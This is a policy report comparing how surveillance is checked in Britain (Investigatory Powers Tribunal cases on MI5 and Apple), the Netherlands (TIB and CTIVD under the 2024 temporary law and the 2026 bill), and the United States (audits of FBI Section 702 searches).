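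Campaign groups can also bring claims without waiting for a victim to come forward. After the Snowden leaks, several asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to rule on GCHQ's practices, and in 2015 it found in favour of two of them. GCHQ had kept Amnesty International's emails for longer than its rules allowed, and had selected emails of the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa for examination without following its own procedure. The tribunal at first named the wrong organisation as the victim of the retention breach and had to correct itself. Neither group could have discovered these breaches alone, and both breaches are of a kind that happens after approval has been given.

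The government has resisted mass complaints. When campaigners encouraged hundreds of people to ask whether GCHQ had spied on them, the government's lawyers argued that the claims placed a heavy burden on the agencies and the tribunal. Burton, in *Human Rights Watch & Ors v SoS*, records that they also argued the claims' apparent aim was to get round "neither confirm nor deny", which suggested "a degree of vexatiousness". The tribunal decided that such claimants had to show why their own situation might put them at risk. This is a low standard, but it rules out complaining simply to find out whether one has been spied on. But the tribunal must now consider complaints from people outside Britain whom British agencies may have watched.

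The state could also tell people that it has watched them. German law, for example, generally requires the intelligence services to notify the target of an interception after it ends, once notice would no longer endanger its purpose. Britain has only a narrow duty, which requires IPCO to notify victims of serious errors. A wider duty would answer the objection most directly, but it could not cover people whom an agency still has good reason to watch, and it would depend on accurate agency records.

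### MI5's unlawful data store

The best example of what a campaign group can achieve is *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service*, a case about MI5's computers ("Security Service" is MI5's formal name). The Investigatory Powers Tribunal gave judgment on 30 January 2023. The two groups, which campaign on civil liberties and privacy, did not have to identify a particular person whose data MI5 had mishandled.

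MI5 had stored material from intercepted communications and hacked devices in a system without proper controls over copying, access and deletion. The tribunal found that since late 2014 MI5 had seriously breached the safeguards that every warrant requires. By 2016 MI5 staff had recognised that the agency might be breaking the law, but it did not tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office until February 2019.

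Meanwhile, MI5 kept applying for warrants and assuring those who approved them that its safeguards were sound. Ministers signed the warrants and, once the double lock came into force, Judicial Commissioners also approved them. Sir Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, concluded in April 2019 that MI5's handling of the data had undoubtedly been unlawful. He could not reconcile what MI5 had told the judges with what it had known for years. The false assurances affected years of warrants. Even a careful judge would have missed them, because the fault lay in a computer system that the applications misdescribed.

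Inspectors had missed the problem too. They investigated within weeks of MI5's admission, but by then it had lasted more than four years. The Home Secretary gave Parliament only a brief account in May 2019. The public learned the details the following month because the government had to disclose documents in a High Court case that Liberty had already brought against its surveillance powers. Liberty and Privacy International took their complaint to the tribunal in 2020.

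The tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully. It also found that Home Secretaries had issued warrants unlawfully, because the Home Office had enough warning by late 2016 to question the safeguards but failed to make adequate enquiries. This second finding means that whoever authorizes an action in advance cannot always rely on the applicant's assurances.

The tribunal's remedies were much weaker than its findings. It declared the conduct unlawful but refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, and it awarded no compensation. By 2023 MI5 had changed its systems under IPCO's supervision, so IPCO had done more than the tribunal to stop the breach. The tribunal contributed a public and binding finding of who was at fault.

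### Agent X: can the tribunal trust the evidence?

The data case concerned false assurances to the people who approve warrants. In the "Agent X" case, MI5 gave false evidence to the courts.

Agent X was a violent neo-Nazi who worked as an MI5 informant. A former partner, known in court as "Beth", accused him of abuse and brought a claim against MI5 in the tribunal. MI5 cited its "neither confirm nor deny" policy and would not tell her whether he had been its agent. Its witness said that MI5 had kept to this policy throughout. ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* reports that an MI5 officer had in fact revealed X's role as an informant to a BBC journalist who was investigating him.

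MI5 misled judges with the false account in three sets of proceedings: the government's application for an injunction against the BBC, Beth's claim in the tribunal, and her High Court challenge to one of the tribunal's rulings. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025), it also misled the special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the interests of a party excluded from a closed hearing.

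IPCO initially came closer to the truth than the courts did. BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that an early draft of an IPCO report contradicted the evidence MI5 had given in court, but IPCO rewrote the report without the contradiction after MI5 gave it false information. An inspection in 2022 had found significant failings in how MI5 managed X as an informant, and IPCO had required immediate changes. Its inspectors could find bad practice in the files, but they still accepted MI5's word on a question of fact.

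The BBC exposed the falsehood, since its own reporter had taken part in the conversation. Two official inquiries, one internal and one commissioned by the Home Secretary, then cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* reports that in July 2025 the High Court found serious procedural deficiencies in MI5's investigations and said "we cannot rely on their conclusions". The court recommended a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The tribunal agreed and formally asked the Commissioner's office (IPCO) to examine whether MI5 had met its duty of candour, which requires it to give a court the full and accurate picture.

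Sir John Goldring, the Deputy Commissioner, led that investigation. Summarising the report in July 2026, IPCO said that the officer who spoke to the journalist knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it. Others in MI5 also knew. The file on Agent X contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry, and MI5 wrongly assured IPCO more than once that it had kept to the policy. MI5's lawyers assumed that the staff who supplied information for witness statements understood their legal duties, and did not explain them.

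MI5's head has since begun a programme of changes, and MI5 has apologised to Beth and paid her compensation. The investigation was awkward, though, because MI5 had also misled the office that conducted it, so Goldring was partly examining how his own organisation had come to accept a false account.

The affair shows that closed hearings, counsel and a legal duty of disclosure were not enough to detect a false statement, even though MI5's own files contained contrary evidence. It does not show that MI5 usually lies to the tribunal. In most surveillance cases, there is no journalist who took part in the conversation at issue and can dispute the agency's account. The tribunal's power to order an unannounced inspection is the most promising answer, provided that inspectors examine the original records rather than just ask the agency what happened.

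### Apple and the secret order

The Agent X case has already affected how much the tribunal trusts the government. In November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed, over the Home Secretary's objections, that a secret order to Apple existed. According to Keenan and Basri, no British court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes.

The order is a "technical capability notice". It requires a company to keep the technical means of carrying out warrants, which can include the ability to remove its own encryption, but it does not itself authorise surveillance. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice in advance. The company can ask for a review and eventually go to the tribunal, but it may not reveal that the notice exists without the government's permission.

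Apple's notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's online storage with keys that Apple does not hold. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had ordered Apple to provide access to this data. Apple withdrew the setting from British users and complained to the tribunal. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal allowed the public to know who the parties were and what the case was about. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own claim.

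The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Keenan and Basri infer that the government had replaced or substantially altered the notice under American pressure. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, and the judges had to decide whether the government could keep refusing to confirm that a notice existed. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe a hearing with a public part, a part that excluded the campaign groups, and a part that excluded Apple as well. Counsel to the tribunal argued for the interests of the excluded parties.

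British courts normally accept the government's assessment of a national security risk unless it is irrational or legally flawed. The judges kept to that principle but added, following the High Court's ruling in the Agent X case, that how much they should defer to an assessment depends on their confidence in how officials prepared it.

The Home Secretary's evidence was not very convincing. A witness said that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice, but newspapers had quoted government sources about it. The government said it had investigated those reports and identified no source, but gave no details, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). The government also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done harm. The US Director of National Intelligence had announced to millions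 of people that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order, as quoted in Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026).

Earlier that year, in February 2026, the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, had reached the opposite result, allowing the Home Office to refuse to say whether it held information about a notice to Apple. The decision, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), relied on an exemption for information connected with security bodies. A member of the public who made a freedom of information request was therefore refused an answer, while a company that already knew about the order and could afford to litigate succeeded.

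Within hours of the ruling, a government spokesperson openly defended "this Technical Capability Notice", saying it simply required Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, with important parts of the case in private. The government could still avoid a ruling by withdrawing the notice or settling the claims. Until the case ends, British customers who had not switched on Advanced Data Protection before Apple withdrew it cannot use it.

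## The Netherlands: moving the check from before an operation to during it

In 2016 Britain added a judge's prior approval to its existing checks. The Netherlands has since moved partly in the other direction, with a law of July 2024 that dropped some prior approvals for investigations into foreign state hackers and instead gave a supervisor the power to stop those operations. This is a rare direct test of replacing approval with supervision, but it began late and has produced little evidence so far.

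### The TIB and the CTIVD

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence agency, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Before either can hack a computer or tap a phone, the responsible minister must give permission, and a board called the TIB must find that permission lawful. The TIB has three members, two with judicial backgrounds and one with technical expertise.

The TIB's annual report for 2025 sets out the five tests the board applies. The operation must be necessary, it must be proportionate, no milder method would work, the agency must target it as narrowly as possible, and the request must meet the formal requirements of the 2017 intelligence law. Permission usually lasts three months. A request for renewal must state what the operation has produced so far, so the board regularly sees actual results as well as expected ones.

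If an agency cannot wait, the minister can give permission orally and the operation starts at once. The TIB reviews the permission afterwards, and if it was unlawful, the agency may have to destroy everything it collected. The agencies used this route for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023.

In 2024 the TIB decided 4,445 requests and found 159 (3.6%) unlawful. In 2025 it decided 4,615 and found 206 (4.5%) unlawful, a rate more than twenty times the British refusal rate. Part of the difference may be procedural. British judges often let an agency revise an application before they decide, whereas the TIB refused the 206 requests and later approved amended versions of about 70% of them. But the other 60 were still 1.3% of all requests that year, several times the British rate.

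The TIB considered more than a quarter of its refusals of AIVD requests avoidable, and about 15% of its refusals of MIVD requests, because the request had left something out, such as another person who used the same device. It linked this partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. An agency that expects an outsider to find its mistakes may put less effort into finding them itself, and refusal figures do not measure that loss of effort.

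Other refusals were about substance. The agencies often wanted to use their powers on "non-targets", people or companies who are not suspected of being a threat but may hold information about someone else. The TIB allows this in some circumstances, but not on the scale the agencies would like. It also refused some operations meant to lead to collecting data about large numbers of people. Where the refused operations were new, the TIB stopped them before they affected anyone, as prior authorization should. The Dutch record is more convincing than the British one on this point.

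The TIB is cheap to run. Its 2025 budget was €2.15 million, or about €470 for each request, not counting the agencies' own work. The TIB handled about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission.

The second body, the CTIVD, checks what the agencies do during and after an operation. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, the CTIVD has direct access to the agencies' computer systems, and their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. Its supervisors' findings under the 2017 law are not binding, which can make progress slow. In December 2023 the CTIVD told the heads of the agencies that some of their regular cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no proper legal basis. The ministers disagreed. The CTIVD took the matter to parliament in February 2025, and the agencies then promised written rules for early 2026.

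A separate department of the CTIVD handles complaints. It received 69 in 2025, investigated and decided six, and upheld all six in whole or in part. These figures are weak evidence about surveillance, because most complaints about the MIVD concerned slow security vetting. Under a Dutch rule that Britain lacks, the minister must in principle look into whether a person can be told that an agency used certain powers on them five years earlier.

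### What the temporary law changed

The temporary law took effect on 1 July 2024 and expires four years later. It supplements the 2017 law in investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands, mainly Russia and China. In a review of the temporary law's first results, the Ministers of the Interior and of Defence (2025) said it was meant to increase speed and agility while keeping safeguards at a high level.

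The law treats each power differently. The last two rows of the table apply to all the agencies' investigations, including those unrelated to hackers.

| Power | What changed | Independent check now |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a computer system before hacking it | The head of the agency can give permission | CTIVD, during and after, binding |
| Technical risks of a hack | The check on risks that arise during the hack moved from the TIB | CTIVD, during and after, binding |
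| Adding a target's device or account to a running hack, wiretap or demand for telecoms data | No fresh request | CTIVD, during and after, binding |
| Sampling internet cables to find useful traffic | The agency need not justify each channel | TIB, beforehand |
| Sharing unexamined samples with a foreign agency | Normally a five-day wait after the CTIVD hears of it | CTIVD, advice only |
| Bulk interception of cable traffic | Clearer criteria for approval | TIB, beforehand |
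| Automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception | Supervision became binding | CTIVD, during and after |
| Keeping a bulk dataset for longer | The minister can extend the period by a year at a time | CTIVD, binding |
| Collecting traffic and location data in real time | A new prior check, following EU case law | TIB, beforehand |

The third row shows most clearly what the Dutch gained and gave up. Suppose the MIVD is hacking the laptop of an officer in a Russian hacking unit, with the TIB's approval, and the officer gets a new phone. Under the 2017 law, the MIVD would write a new request, the minister would have to agree, and the TIB would review it, normally within a week. By then the officer might be using another device. Under the temporary law, the MIVD adds the phone to the running operation and the agency's head notifies the CTIVD.

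The CTIVD's supervisors can then look in the MIVD's systems to see why it thought the phone was the officer's and what data it took. If they find the addition unlawful, they can order the MIVD to stop, destroy the data, or both. A minister who disagrees can appeal to the Council of State, whose judicial division is the country's highest administrative court. The temporary law created this right of appeal, which also covers the TIB's decisions under that law.

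If the phone actually belongs to the officer's daughter, the new arrangement is worse for her. The TIB might have asked who else used it, while the CTIVD would find out only after the MIVD had read her messages. Destroying the data limits the harm but does not undo it. But the CTIVD is more likely than the TIB to discover that the MIVD's reasons were false.

### Fifteen months without full supervision

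When the law took effect, the CTIVD was ready to supervise only a few of the powers. In 2022 the government had promised it ten extra posts and the office space for them, but providing the space took years. The CTIVD (2025) told parliament in a letter that it moved into a second, temporary building in April 2025 and resumed hiring once it knew it would have the space. In June it began supervising a small number of trial operations under the other powers, and on 1 October 2025 it reached full supervision of everything except automated analysis.

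The TIB had meanwhile said it would review requests under the temporary law only if the CTIVD was able to supervise the operations that followed. Without that condition, the agencies might have spent more than a year using the loosened powers with neither check in place. But the condition also meant that the agencies could barely use powers that parliament had given them against Russia and China. They tried adding new devices and accounts in three pilot requests. Even in all of 2025, only 70 of the 4,615 requests to the TIB relied on the temporary law.

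Luckily, the TIB insisted on this condition. A legislature that wants to move a check could write it into the law, so that the old check ends only when the new supervisor has the staff and access to take over.

By December 2025 the CTIVD had not issued any binding ruling that an operation was unlawful. It regards such a ruling as a last resort and wrote in its letter that milder interventions had worked, partly because the agencies knew it could go further. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because full supervision was only two months old at the time and the agencies had hardly used the powers in question. The ministers also gave a milder account of the CTIVD's conversations with the agencies about binding supervision. In answers to members of parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), they said the CTIVD had been asking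 for clarification.

The agencies have not used automated analysis, the power closest to AI. It would let software search for patterns in the metadata from bulk interception, which records who contacted whom and when. The TIB and the CTIVD disagree with the agencies about how broadly an article of the 2017 law applies, and the agencies held off using the power while the CTIVD tried to find a solution. In April 2026 the ministers said talks were continuing. If the talks failed, they expected that one of the overseers would have to issue a binding ruling, which the minister could then appeal to the Council of State.

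The Dutch trial therefore cannot yet show whether a supervisor would notice if a system's errors gradually grew. The CTIVD is still finding out which systems the agencies use. In autumn 2025 it announced an exploratory inquiry into their use of AI and automated analysis, to get a general picture of the applications and estimate the risks to people's rights. It will then decide whether to investigate the legality of that use.

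### Slower approvals and the first appeal

Some of the remaining prior reviews became slower. In a few cases under the temporary law, the TIB took more than four weeks to decide. The ministers called this disproportionate and proposed a statutory deadline, though they agreed that the TIB needs enough time to form a judgment.

The TIB (2025), in its own letter to parliament, attributed the delays largely to the new right of appeal. It used to explain in its decisions what was wrong with a request. Now it has to cover every legal point in case the Council of State reviews the decision, and a single appeal takes a small organisation a lot of time. Other requests took no longer than before. The law was meant to speed up operations, but the right of appeal, which the ministers consider a success, slowed some of them down.

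The only appeal so far suggests that the right to appeal is still worth having. The defence minister challenged a TIB decision on bulk interception that did not involve cables, and in May 2025 the Council of State ruled for the minister. It found that the TIB had misunderstood how far the permission went and how the agency would reduce the data it collected, so it annulled the decision and told the TIB to decide again on the correct facts. An approver can wrongly refuse a request as well as wrongly approve one, and before 2024 a minister could not go to court if the TIB had misread a lawful request.

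The TIB also found two other requests under the temporary law unlawful in 2025. In one, the MIVD had not explained why the temporary law applied. In the other, the MIVD asked to hack a system without describing technical risks that the TIB already knew about. The second case is a small exception to the rule that an approver sees only what the applicant writes. The TIB is a specialist board that reads nearly a hundred requests a week, so it builds up knowledge of its own.

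That familiarity can also make an approver accommodating. In one case the TIB expected to find the renewal of a years-old operation unlawful under the temporary law, and worried that the operation would have to stop during an appeal. It suggested that the agency also apply under the 2017 law. The agency did, and the TIB approved the second request immediately. The board says it had national security in mind. The second request may well have been lawful, but the approver was advising the applicant on how to keep an operation going.

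### Is the extra speed worth it?

The agencies argue that hostile hackers change their methods faster than a board can review requests. A week's delay matters if an attacker can abandon a server in an hour. The urgent procedure is of limited help because the agency must still write a full request for each new hack and may have to destroy what it finds. In July 2024 the two overseers complained that, in most urgent cases over the previous six months, the written request had not reached the TIB as promptly as the law requires.

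It is unclear whether the temporary law has helped to catch anyone. According to the ministers' review, which relied on interviews inside the two agencies, adding devices without a fresh request had made operations more effective, and bulk interception had given the agencies a better view of hostile states. The TIB did not see the significant extra yield that the agencies had promised from hacking in the results listed in renewal requests. It also still worried that cable interception collected a lot of data for little relevant intelligence. The people interviewed had an interest in keeping the powers, and there were few renewals. Everyone involved agrees that it is too early for a full picture.

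Critics fear that moving a check to a later stage will also weaken it. Members of parliament from the left-wing party GroenLinks-PvdA argued that the incomplete trial of the temporary law should not decide the shape of a permanent law. The ministers accepted that the agencies had hardly been able to use important parts of the temporary law, but their expectations remained positive.

After a referendum on the 2017 law, the government promised to filter out traffic from services such as Netflix and Spotify before analysts could reach it. The temporary law made an exception to that promise for investigations of state hackers, since attackers can hide in such traffic. The ministers then found it unworkable to run two filtering systems and proposed to extend the exception to all bulk interception, after a debate in parliament. Both overseers said they had no objection, but the proposal shows how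 an exception made for one threat can become the general rule for practical reasons.

### The 2026 bill

On 28 August 2026 the government published a draft of the permanent law for public consultation. It would replace both the 2017 law and the temporary one. According to the government's announcement, *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), the agencies currently need a prior check for every individual hack. Under the bill they could act faster when it is perfectly clear who the adversary is.

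The bill would merge the TIB and the CTIVD into a single College van Toetsing en Toezicht (review and supervision board), with separate departments for prior review, supervision and complaints. The new board could stop investigations, and a court would settle disputes over its binding decisions. Both bodies had asked for a merger. The temporary law already lets them share information, and they say their work increasingly overlaps. A combined body could use what its supervisors learn when reviewing later requests. But as at IPCO, those supervisors would also have to inspect operations that their colleagues had approved. The TIB and the CTIVD acknowledge this and point to foreign oversight bodies that have organised themselves to avoid bias.

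The bill, the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, would create a "risk application" category for certain algorithms and other automated tools. The agencies would have to keep records of their use of these tools so that others can check whether it was lawful. Agency heads would be responsible for measures to promote the quality of automated processing. Each agency would also need an independent compliance office, and an audit office to check that the compliance office works.

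Good records are essential for finding a fault that repeats across thousands of results, since a supervisor can hardly reconstruct what a model did months ago without them. Their usefulness will depend on what the agencies must record, which the bill leaves to a later government decree. A log showing only that an analyst ran a tool on a certain day would not help anyone find out whether its results were right.

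In a joint response on 9 September 2026, which the CTIVD (2026) summarised on its website, the two overseers called the bill unbalanced because it widens the agencies' powers while weakening some safeguards or moving them to a later stage. They questioned whether several parts were necessary and proportionate, including those on bulk data and on automation such as AI. They also objected that ministers could delegate more decisions to the agencies, which would leave both ministers and parliament further from those decisions. They welcomed the compliance and audit offices, provided they are independent in practice.

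The overseers' complaint about resources has the strongest evidence. Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026) reports them saying that the new board would get too little money and too few staff. The CTIVD waited years for ten posts and the office space for them, and a supervisor that short of resources cannot make up for the loss of prior approval. Their general criticism of later checks is harder to assess. They accepted the move towards supervision under the temporary law as long as the supervisor's decisions were binding, and the bill does provide for binding decisions.

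When the government published the bill, the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, had promised "robust" oversight, according to Nieuws.nl's *Yeşilgöz* (2026). The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, had said that new safeguards would protect people against arbitrary and unlawful use of the powers. These assurances cover what the new board may do, but not whether it will have enough staff to do it.

Members of parliament raised similar worries in a debate on 3 September. One said it seemed an odd moment to weaken oversight, since the TIB had found more requests unlawful in the past year. However, Nieuws.nl's *Zorgen in Kamer over toezicht AIVD en MIVD-wet* (2026) reported little fundamental opposition to the bill. In October the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also called for effective safeguards and robust oversight, according to Nieuws.nl's *College* (2026).

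The bill is still a draft. The Council of State must advise on it, and the government hopes to send it to parliament in the first half of 2027. The new law would have to be in force by 1 July 2028, when the temporary one expires.

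## FBI searches of intercepted messages: what audits found

The Dutch parliament dropped some prior approvals and relied more on supervision, while the United States did nearly the opposite. Auditors found so many improper FBI searches of intercepted messages that the bureau, and later Congress, required staff to get approval from the FBI's own lawyers, rather than a judge, before searching.

The intercepted messages come from surveillance under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules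 for choosing targets and handling the results once a year, but no judge approves individual targets. This amounts to approving the whole system for a limited time.

When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives material on about 4% of targets, and its staff can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. Staff must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, but they do not need a judge's approval for each search.

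### Who checks the searches

The main auditors are lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who are independent of the FBI but belong to the same department. Until 2024 they reviewed FBI offices in rotation, checking some of the searches at each. They must report every breach they find to the surveillance court, which considers the reports in its yearly review. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, the court can order changes, or limit or end the government's use of the power.

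The FBI also set up its own Office of Internal Auditing in 2020. For its first audit of searches, the office sampled 2,159 from the year to March 2021 and found that 18% did not meet the legal standard. In a second sample, of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022, 4% did not meet it. The Justice Department's lawyers found failure rates of about 9.4% in 2021 and 3.1% in 2022. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the FBI's auditors included material from other kinds of surveillance, but both show a large improvement.

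*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) is the source of these figures and the main source for what follows. Congress ordered the report from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

Justice Department lawyers noticed improper searches increasing from about 2016. Many came from a tool that let staff search for a long list of people at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The FBI responded in 2019 by making staff choose a reason, often from a menu, before they could read the results of a search for an American.

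In 2020 and 2021 the auditors still found FBI staff searching the messages without the specific facts that the rules required. The staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of involvement in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's interpretation of the standard "unreasonably lenient".

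Many other improper searches were accidents. To avoid missing threats, the FBI had set its software to include Section 702 material in every search unless the user opted out. As a result, staff who meant to search other files also searched intercepted messages without knowing it.

From 2018, the law already required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches aimed only at finding evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several breaches of the requirement. In practice, the requirement depended on auditors to find violations. When the department reported that the FBI had run no crime-only searches for Americans in three months, the court wrote that this "strains credulity".

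The auditors found several thousand more improper searches in 2022 and 2023. The court said in 2023 that the government had reported no violations on the earlier scale, but it warned that serious ones might have gone undetected because the auditors could examine only a fraction of all searches.

### Why the number of searches fell

The table shows the number of FBI searches for Americans in each year ending in November. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General published the figures up to 2024, and the 2025 figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

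| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 material excluded by default; FBI lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more; typed reasons replace the menu |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless searches; lawyer's approval for every batch |
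| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyer's approval for every search for an American; ban on most crime-only searches |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI begins recording some searches it had missed |

The 96% fall in searches between 2021 and 2022 exaggerates the change. Most of the jump in 2021 came from batches of searches in a single investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. The number of searches in 2022 was 86% lower than in 2020.

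The FBI also changed how it counts searches. It used to count every search, including repeats of the same name, as ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* explains. The figures in the table count each search term once. By the old method, the total fell from nearly 3.4 million to about 204,000, according to Fox News. That is a 94% drop, so the new method explains almost none of the decline, though comparing an old figure with a new one would be misleading.

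The redesign explains much more of the fall in searches. In April 2022 the court compared the three months after the FBI changed the default setting with three months earlier in 2021. The court called the change the "only apparent explanation" for the steep fall. Requiring approval for large batches probably also helped. Staff ran 51 such batches in spring 2022 and one in autumn 2023. Requiring staff to type a reason seems to have improved the quality of searches more than it reduced their number, by making staff think about the legal standard before they searched.

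The audits helped mostly by showing what needed redesigning. The Justice Department's lawyers had traced many of the improper searches to the default setting and the batch tool, and the department's leaders ordered the new default. But by then auditors had been reporting a growing problem for about five years, and their findings were not enough to fix it until the software changed.

The 90% fall between 2023 and 2024 is harder to explain. It coincided with the rule that an FBI lawyer must approve every search for an American, but nobody has formally analysed the causes. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general that the paperwork, the auditors' questions and the fear of punishment, or "FISA jail", might be discouraging searches. That fear was out of proportion to the risk, as the FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it had reviewed under its new disciplinary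 rules by November 2024. None of the staff who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they had heard of colleagues who were.

Some of the searches the FBI did not run may have been worth running. Several officials were very worried that the FBI could miss a threat, although the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes no case in which it did. A low number of searches is good for privacy, but it does not show that the checks are stopping the right searches.

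### What the auditors still cannot see

The 2024 law also required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labels as a search for an American. In the first year, the department's lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches and found 127 that broke the rules. Only 68 of those failed the legal standard itself. Of these, 37 were typing mistakes, 13 were too broad, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Most of the failures happened when the person running the search typed something different from what an FBI lawyer had approved, so the lawyer could not have caught the error but an auditor could.

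ODNI's *Section 702 By The Numbers* (2026) gives a more recent compliance rate of 98.9%. These rates are good, but they cover only searches that the FBI has labelled correctly. If someone labels a search for an American as a search for a foreigner, it avoids both the lawyer's approval and the full audit. The Justice Department's lawyers checked about 11,000 searches labelled as foreign and found that 66, or 0.6%, were for Americans. One person using outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. If the FBI ran, for example, 500,000 foreign-labelled searches a year, the same rate would mean about 3,000 unapproved searches for Americans.

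An unknown number of searches also went unrecorded because of a software feature. It let FBI staff choose a person from a list of people in contact with a target and bring up that person's messages. The Justice Department's lawyers have no direct access to the system, and learned about the feature only in August 2024. They concluded that each use was a separate search, but the system had kept no record of these searches. The FBI turned the feature off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper records and prompts. Some of the rise in the 2025 total may therefore come from counting a kind of search that earlier totals left out.

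The problem may go further. The surveillance court issued a classified opinion on 17 March 2026, and The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that it requires agencies to rebuild their filter tools to follow the rules on searches for Americans. Senators agreed in April to press for the opinion's release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). In June the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, wrote that the government was still obstructing Senator Ron Wyden's attempts to get it published. Outsiders can't judge how serious the fault was until the opinion is public.

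The FBI's auditors have built a training tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. Its developers were also exploring machine learning to help staff write their reasons for a search. This could make the reasons clearer, but it could also remove much of their value, since staff would no longer have to work out for themselves whether the search was justified.

### Should a judge approve each search?

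Supporters of a warrant rule think the audits show that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves. The Brennan Center, a legal research and campaign group, argues that abuses through filter tools are probably going undetected. It wants agents to get a warrant, or a similar order from the surveillance court, before they read Americans' messages collected under Section 702.

A warrant rule would have stopped some of the abuses. A judge would almost certainly have refused a request to search for 19,000 campaign donors, and probably nobody would have dared to ask. But the rule would not have stopped the accidental searches, because people who don't know they are searching intercepted messages won't apply for a warrant. The new default setting was a better way to prevent those.

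One objection to a warrant rule, that the FBI runs too many searches for judges to review, is much weaker than it was in 2022. That year the FBI would have needed more than 300 warrants a day, which the surveillance court's 11 judges could not have handled. At the 2025 level it would need about 20 a day, roughly what Britain's Judicial Commissioners already handle. The American judges would still need help, because they also have their ordinary courts to run. The Brennan Center's proposal would reduce the number of warrants further by requiring one only to read what a search had found, since many searches find nothing.

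The evidence on delay comes from the FBI's internal approvals. FBI staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the bureau's lawyers generally approve ordinary searches promptly. Searches on politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects need the deputy director's approval, and some of those requests waited weeks or months. A court might be slower than the bureau's lawyers, so a warrant rule would need an emergency exception, like the one in the present rule.

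The stronger objection to a warrant rule is that it would, in practice, ban some searches. To get an ordinary surveillance order against an American, the government must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. The FBI often can't show that at the start of an investigation, and that standard will never fit a victim of foreign hackers. Congress could let victims consent to a search, but that would not help when the FBI is searching to find out who the victims are.

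In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI should have had a warrant to search for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man convicted of trying to support terrorists. She let the prosecution keep its evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. Her ruling does not bind other courts because she is a trial judge. *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) discusses the case.

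### Congress and the lapse of the law

In April 2024 an amendment to require warrants for these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212, as Gaby Del Valle reported in *House votes to reauthorize FISA, without the warrant requirement amendment*. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years with the internal approvals and audits described above.

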